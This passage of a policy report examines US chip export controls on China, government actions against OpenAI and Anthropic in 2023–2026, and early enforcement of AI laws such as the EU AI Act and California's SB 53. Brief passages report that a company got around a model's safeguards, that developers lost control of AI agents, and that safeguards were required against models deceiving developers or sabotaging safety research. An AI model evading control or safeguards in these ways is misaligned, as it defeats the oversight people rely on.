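Scarcity also helps China in two ways. Developers that are short of chips have more reason to find ways to use fewer. Chinese chipmakers also gain customers. If a Chinese chip does 60% of the work of an Nvidia chip at 80% of the price, nobody who can buy from Nvidia will want it. Once Nvidia is out of the market, the Chinese company can sell everything it makes and spend the proceeds on a better chip.

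The limits on chip exports increase demand for Chinese alternatives. But the United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that produce advanced chips, which holds back the supply of those alternatives.

### Signs of weakening

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives who want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate the harm, but admitting that they are falling behind could put off investors and recruits.

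The companies' attempted purchases are better evidence of a chip shortage. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 H200-class chips and received approval for 75,000. Its request equaled more than half the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in December 2025. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so the true shortage was probably smaller than these figures suggest. But CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. They would be unlikely to order so many weaker cards if they had enough good chips.

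Prices support the same conclusion. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That figure comes from one unnamed person, and Beijing's own import limits must account for part of the rise.

The most direct estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power is now rather old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and counted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented did not count as Chinese.

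China's own chip production has been small. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which suggests Kessler's estimate was low. Huawei's chips were not as good as the H100, and even 600,000 H100s would be about a third of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. CNA says Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities.

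### DeepSeek and the value of efficiency

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, performed well despite being trained on few chips. According to the company's technical report, the final training run used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, a widely quoted figure that leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Meta had used 30.8 million H100 hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, and V3 outperformed it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

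Much of the saving came from techniques that any developer would want. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process than 16-bit ones. One technique was a more direct response to the export controls. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, but Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to other chips to satisfy the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers therefore set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and scheduled data transfers to happen during calculations.

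Other Chinese companies have made similar savings. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. Alibaba reported in 2025 that sharing chips between models cut the number of chips it needed to serve several dozen models from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba's savings came mostly from models that customers rarely used, so a popular chatbot would benefit much less.

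These results show resilience, but more efficient methods don't make up for a lack of chips if competitors can copy them. DeepSeek published its methods. If a method halves the computing that a model needs, a developer with ten times as many chips can use it too and keep its tenfold advantage.

Even small shipments of chips may matter. CNA reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in less than 12 days. This supports the case against such sales in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), although today's frontier models take far more computing to train than V3 did.

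### What the lag between models shows

Epoch AI estimates the average lag at four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the open-weight lag at four to seven months, though its estimate covers only cyber tasks. The lags are short enough for critics of the controls to cite as evidence of failure, but supporters can point out that a lag exists.

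The seven-month lag supports neither conclusion, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls. The controls have added five months if Chinese models would otherwise have trailed by two, but nothing if they would have trailed by seven anyway. Epoch AI's average for Chinese models doesn't help, because it begins in 2023 and so has no period before the first controls for comparison.

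A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips might translate into a delay. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer with a fraction 1/r of the leader's training compute would then need to wait

lag = 8 × log₂(r) months

for better methods to make up the difference. Half the compute means a lag of 8 months, and a quarter means 16. If Chinese developers had one-fifth of the compute, as the 2025 estimate of national shares would suggest, they should trail by about 19 months.

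The actual lag is much shorter, for several possible reasons. National totals don't show how much computing goes into any one model, and Chinese developers have kept adding chips. They can also learn from American models, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If imitation keeps Chinese developers close, the lag could stay at seven months however many chips they had, as long as they had enough to imitate.

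Chinese developers have also had more computing power than the rules were meant to allow. Until November 2026 they could rent advanced chips abroad, and smugglers have brought an unknown number into China. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, but they can't show whether those chips were in China or rented abroad. Either way, the lag partly reflects gaps in the controls, so it is weak evidence of what a complete ban would do.

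The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leaders start improving twice as fast and the followers stay four months behind, the gap doubles. This matters more for cyberattacks, where the side with the better model may find a flaw first, than for office work that an older model can already do.

### The cost to American suppliers

Export controls also cost the companies that can no longer sell. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in total, relative to what the market would predict, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they compensated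 by forming new supply links at home or in friendly countries.

That study covers many kinds of goods, and AI chips may now be an exception. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 when it could no longer sell its stock of H20s to China. But *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 rule, the investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, but Nvidia said its total revenue would not suffer. Both could be right if other customers are waiting to buy the chips that China can't have. The controls would cost Nvidia much more in a year when it had chips left over.

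China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of that month.

### Two supply chains

The controls are also splitting the market for AI hardware and its software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN, so a developer that switches has to adapt its programs and find new faults in them. This work at first discourages Chinese companies from leaving Nvidia, but once they have switched, it discourages them from going back. Each engineer who works on CANN also makes it more useful to the next one.

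The split has probably gone furthest in running models for users. According to the July report that CNA cites, Chinese officials wanted companies to run their models on domestic processors but said the companies could get some H200s for training. Running a finished model is easier to move to domestic chips than training because it needs fewer chips to work closely together. The split is still far from complete, since the 3 million graphics cards on order will tie their buyers to Nvidia's software for years.

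### Delay or a stronger rival

Supporters of the controls say that they give the United States time. In April 2026, just after a classified briefing, the Republican chairmen of two House committees said that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race", but they gave no public evidence (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious financial interest in the matter, had long argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

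In 2026 the Chinese government held back imports of Nvidia's H200, and a vice-president of the Chinese semiconductor association advised companies to be cautious about ordering it, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. This counts against Huang's argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, since Beijing should then have welcomed the H200. China had wanted to make its own chips since well before 2022, so its industry would have grown in any case.

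The controls may still have made China more determined to make its own chips. Over several years, Washington blocked particular chips, allowed them and then blocked them again, so no Chinese company could count on a steady supply. Permission to buy H200s couldn't remove that uncertainty, because this administration or the next could withdraw it. If the controls did increase China's determination, they helped create a rival that would remain even if they were lifted.

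Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls might cost Chinese developers half their computing for five years and then leave them with a chip industry that outsells Nvidia in much of the world. Whether that would be a success for the United States depends on what happens in AI during the five years. The two accounts do make different predictions, though:

| What to measure | If the controls mainly cause delay | If they mainly build a rival |
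|---|---|---|
| Price of Nvidia chips in China compared with elsewhere | Stays far higher | Falls as Chinese chips replace them |
| Chips used to train the best Chinese models | Nvidia's, old or rented | Chinese |
| Chinese AI chips sold in other countries | Few | A growing share |
| Performance of the best Chinese chip relative to Nvidia's | Flat or falling | Rising |

None of these measurements is conclusive alone. For example, the price of Nvidia chips in China would also fall if Beijing forbade companies to use them.

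The November rule offers a better test. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Some Chinese developers presumably rented much more abroad than others, so researchers could compare how often the two groups release models, how strictly they ration use and what they charge, before and after the deadline. They would need to know how much each company rented. The data-centre operators should have this information, since the rule requires them to check who their customers are.

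The comparison would have the usual weaknesses of difference-in-differences. It would cover perhaps ten companies, and those that lose their foreign chips will compete for computing inside China, which would raise the others' costs too.

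## Government orders against single AI developers

The chip controls apply to all of China's AI developers, but some government orders bind a single company. Italy issued such an order against OpenAI in 2023. The US government acted twice against Anthropic in 2026, first over military contracts and then over exports.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. The authority's main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model.

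*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT block and then recovered. Only 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, so the drop amounts to about one fewer release per 80 users a day. Their total activity on the site showed no clear change, so the study does not support the much-repeated claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output. Italians also searched more for tools that disguise a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that time spent getting around the block caused the dip.

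The same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different result. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and used different measures of output. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although this group did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT's code at the time contained many errors that beginners struggled to spot.

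In both versions of the study, the largest effects lasted about two days. Programmers could disguise their location or switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the order did not cover. Neither version measured what OpenAI lost, and data from a few working days can't show what a year-long block would have done.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

The second case began with a disagreement over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right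 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

Anthropic could not enforce the limits, since it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop it. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about whether the military planned such uses than about whether a supplier could forbid them.

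On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to the military. His other threat was to treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, under which he could compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February.

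The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal notice, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower, excluding the company only from supplying national security systems. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

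### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures under the first law on 26 March. In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second, so Anthropic remained excluded under that law. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during the war with Iran, which had begun at the end of February.

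On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures in her case were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under a statute written to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. A four-page memo contained the government's entire reasoning. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but not that it could impose these wider penalties.

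The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a hostile motive, but held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), does not. A reasonable fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation was therefore enough. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

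The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and differences in wording can't explain this disagreement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals judges saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. Lin had considered and rejected that explanation. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

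The better argument for the Pentagon is about reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's first announcement did.

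The Pentagon has not changed its position since Lin's ruling. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the appeals court had confirmed it (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to it.

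In the meantime, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects case-by-case arguments over whether these requirements cover administrative work that only indirectly supports a contract.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic lost some business because of the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude before the March injunction, and that many sought to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about being associated with it.

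Anthropic's finance chief said that if the full measures stood, the company expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

Some customers lost very little by leaving Anthropic. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected minimal impact because it did not depend on any single model supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Contractors that already buy from several developers can drop one quickly, as websites dropped vendors in the week of the GDPR deadline.

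Yet Anthropic also grew. O'Brien and Toropin report that in the first week of March, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, by the company's own count, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in over 20 countries. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion in February and over $30 billion in April.

Later figures allow a longer series. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months. Together these imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. At annual rates, the series looks like this:

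| Period in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | Company announcement |
| January to March | about $19 billion | Calculated |
| April | over $30 billion | Company announcement |
| April to June | about $46 billion | Calculated |
| July to September | about $67 billion | Calculated |

### Why the growth does not prove a backlash

A backlash, in the sense used for banned parties, would mean that Anthropic gained customers because the government restricted it. The doubling of its revenue run-rate in two months doesn't establish this, because its revenue was already growing very fast. If the run-rate had been growing tenfold a year, it would have risen by nearly half in those two months without any dispute, from $14 billion to about $21 billion. Other causes, such as new products, could account for the remaining $9 billion.

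The new sign-ups can explain only a tiny part of the rise. A million a day for a month would be 30 million people. If 5% of them bought a $20 monthly subscription, they would add $360 million a year, or about 2% of the $16 billion increase. The rest must have come mainly from businesses and existing users. Some businesses may have admired Anthropic's stand, but the ones in the court record were worried about it. The sign-ups jumped in the week of the dispute, which suggests public sympathy, but they are poor evidence that the designation was good for business.

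The growth doesn't show that the finance chief's forecast was wrong either. His forecast assumed that all of the measures would stay in force, and Lin suspended most of them within a month. Anthropic could also have lost $3 billion and still grown quickly, because that is only 9% of what it took in over the first nine months of the year.

Anthropic gave the forecast to a court while asking it for protection, so it had a reason to stress the harm. It published the sign-ups and run-rates when it wanted to attract customers and investors. The revenue figures in the prospectus are more reliable, because securities law penalises companies for misleading investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the prospectus also lists the Pentagon among its risks, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus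 Shows* (2026) covers a warning about customer relationships. These warnings are less informative than the revenue figures, because companies routinely list such risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Bad news may also have causes other than the government's actions. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 146% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which Thezvi attributes to disappointing models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic retained their data from its newest model, and a strong release from OpenAI. Freedom Bunker connects a fall in the shares to Michael's CNBC interview. They were trading at about $88 that morning, down from $111.50 at the previous day's open, but they had already fallen to $97.17 at the close before he spoke.

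### The June export order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic because it thought the safeguards on a new model were too easy to defeat. This was nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's earlier objection, which was to limits on what Claude could do.

The model was Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that month. It is a version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government acted after a company, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a way around these safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that competitors' public models had similar weaknesses.

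On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export restriction did not forbid sales to Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly verify everyone's nationality.

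On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to help develop standards for future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

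It is hard to say how much this changed Anthropic's conduct. The company already looked for security risks, so the first pledge may have added little. The effect of the second depends on what the standards end up requiring. The third is more concrete, because officials can at least tell whether reports arrive. If the pledges mainly produce documents, they will be what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance. None of them includes a public test that a model must pass, so rivals can't learn from them how to avoid a similar order.

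The approval process may matter more than the pledges. For 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's approval to sell its best model worldwide, although no law required AI models to be licensed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The order probably did little lasting commercial damage. Customers had used Fable 5 for only a few days and could return to the older models they already knew. The same 18-day withdrawal would have done far more damage if thousands of businesses had built the model into their software.

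### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

The government also slowed down Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. On 26 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that at the government's request it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected partners the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, attribute this to pressure from the administration and link it to the order against Anthropic. OpenAI complied but said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

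This looks like deterrence, since OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because GPT-5.6 was also very capable and a cautious launch has commercial benefits. Either way, the request makes it harder to measure the order's effect by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI had a good opportunity to win customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but it could not offer its own newest model to everyone. Any estimate that treated OpenAI as unrestricted would therefore understate how much the order hurt Anthropic.

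### Why developers met some demands and resisted another

The four cases differ in what the government asked for and what it would have cost to agree:

| Case | Demand | Cost of agreeing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Better privacy information, a way to object, age checks | New notices and forms | OpenAI complied |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Claude for all lawful uses | Two limits that Anthropic considers essential | Anthropic refused and sued |
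| Export order, 2026 | Better protection against misuse | Security and reporting pledges | Anthropic withdrew the models, then gave the pledges |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Early access for approved partners only | A slower launch | OpenAI complied and objected |

Clear demands help a company comply, but clarity can't be the main reason for these outcomes. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand, which was at least as clear as Italy's. The export order left Anthropic much less sure what would satisfy the government, yet the company reached a settlement in under three weeks.

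What each company stood to lose by agreeing better explains its response. OpenAI could meet Italy's demands without changing its business. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The limits also have commercial value if employees and customers choose Anthropic for its caution, though nobody has measured that value. The direct Pentagon sales Anthropic gave up were small in comparison. The agreement was worth $200 million over two years, and each year's share was less than 1% of Anthropic's $14 billion annualized revenue. Anthropic could lose much more in sales to contractors, but it could hope that a court would remove that threat.

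A company may negotiate rather than sue even when the legal basis for an order is weak. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, the export order raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models, but Anthropic negotiated. One likely reason is that a lawsuit could have taken too long. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after suing, which is about how long the whole export order lasted, and another court refused it similar relief. Fable 5 might have been obsolete by the time the courts fully settled an export case, since the most capable model typically leads for about seven weeks. The Pentagon dispute concerned terms that would apply to every future model, so a ruling would still be useful after months or years.

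Anthropic depended more on the Commerce Department than on the Pentagon, because it could replace the military as a customer but could not find another authority to let foreigners use its best models. The government also depended on Anthropic, which put the company in a position to resist longer than most. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after banning it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying a Mythos model in April.

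A penalty also changes conduct only if the company can avoid it by complying. The government told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company the penalty. If she was right, Anthropic had little to gain by accepting them. Under the export order, by contrast, Anthropic got its models back soon after giving the pledges, just as a refinery loses its high-priority label after making repairs.

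### How rivals responded to the Pentagon's order

Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal that in effect replaced Claude with ChatGPT in classified military work. An order against one developer can therefore strengthen another without changing what the government buys. It can also make the market more concentrated. For example, if the government excluded the leader from a market split 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the other two suppliers ended up with 60 and 40 percent, the concentration index would rise from 3,800 to 5,200.

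OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend its agreement with the Pentagon. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In an internal note, Amodei dismissed the protections as "safety theater", though he later apologised for it. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because that depends on the exact terms of the contract and how the Pentagon applies them.

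Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. Four technology trade associations also filed in support. One of them, CCIA, later criticised the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. The associations' member companies had a reason to help a competitor, since the government could use the same power against them. This apparently mattered more to them than the prospect of winning Anthropic's customers, although an association's brief costs each member very little, and OpenAI's deal shows that a company can profit from a rival's exclusion while its own employees oppose it.

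The greater risk may be that developers stop proposing limits. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI's request for protections is evidence against the strongest form of this warning, because OpenAI made it after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic. But OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude, and a smaller developer without that advantage might not ask for protections.

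## How developers have behaved under the AI laws so far

The orders against OpenAI and Anthropic each bound one company. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that bind every large AI developer, but regulators have barely begun to enforce them. So far, accidents and competition seem to have changed developers' conduct more than these laws have.

### What the laws require

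The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office, which has about 125 staff, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

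| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | All developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
| Main duties | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Publish safety protocols and risk assessments, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |
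| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical or biological weapons among the severe risks that concern the EU. In California, developers must report incidents such as unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems to the state's emergency-services office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

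The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. For a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover, the EU's cap of 3% comes to €1.2 billion. California's cap is $1 million, which is less than the same company's revenue for 15 minutes. If the company had a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine for a violation, its expected penalty would be €120 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. The California penalty would hardly deter a company that stood to gain millions by skipping a test.

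€15 million is the maximum fine only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of it, compared with 3% for a large developer. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, but an investor in a small developer might still worry about it.

The Commission can also keep a model off the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the €40 billion developer earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a ban that stopped all of those sales would cost it about €190 million a week, reaching the amount of the maximum fine in a little over six weeks.

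### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, while others must prove in some other way that they comply.

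OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025) and criticized the rest for "overreach" (TechInformed). Meta signed none of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes none of the leading Chinese developers.

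These signatures are weak evidence that the code changed anyone's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks in 2023 and Google had done so in 2024, so they probably had less to change than Meta or xAI. Signing also doesn't show that a developer is safe. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had lost control of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own. Three of the four had signed the full code and one had refused. Counting incidents is not a fair way to compare their records, because a developer that looks harder for problems will find more of them.

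The best-known delays to AI products in Europe came before the AI Act took effect and had other causes. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU nearly four months later than in America, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, mainly because of a dispute over whether the GDPR allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Apple delayed its AI features the same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. To test the common prediction that the AI Act would lead companies to withhold products from Europe, anyone comparing release dates there and in America would need to separate the Act's effects from those of these older laws.

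American law can also delay European access to AI models. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US export order, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

### A law that enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 lets developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks, but requires them to follow what they publish. The first prominent accusation that a company had failed to do so came within six weeks.

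In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading, saying that high cyber capability alone did not make the safeguards necessary, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

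The dispute points to a weakness in laws that hold developers to their own promises. A developer that promises three outside tests before each release and carries out two has broken the law. Another that promises "appropriate testing" and carries out one test probably hasn't, even though it tested less. Lawyers at both companies will prefer vague promises. That could lead to what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance, in which developers write longer documents without reducing the danger.

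Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026 it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

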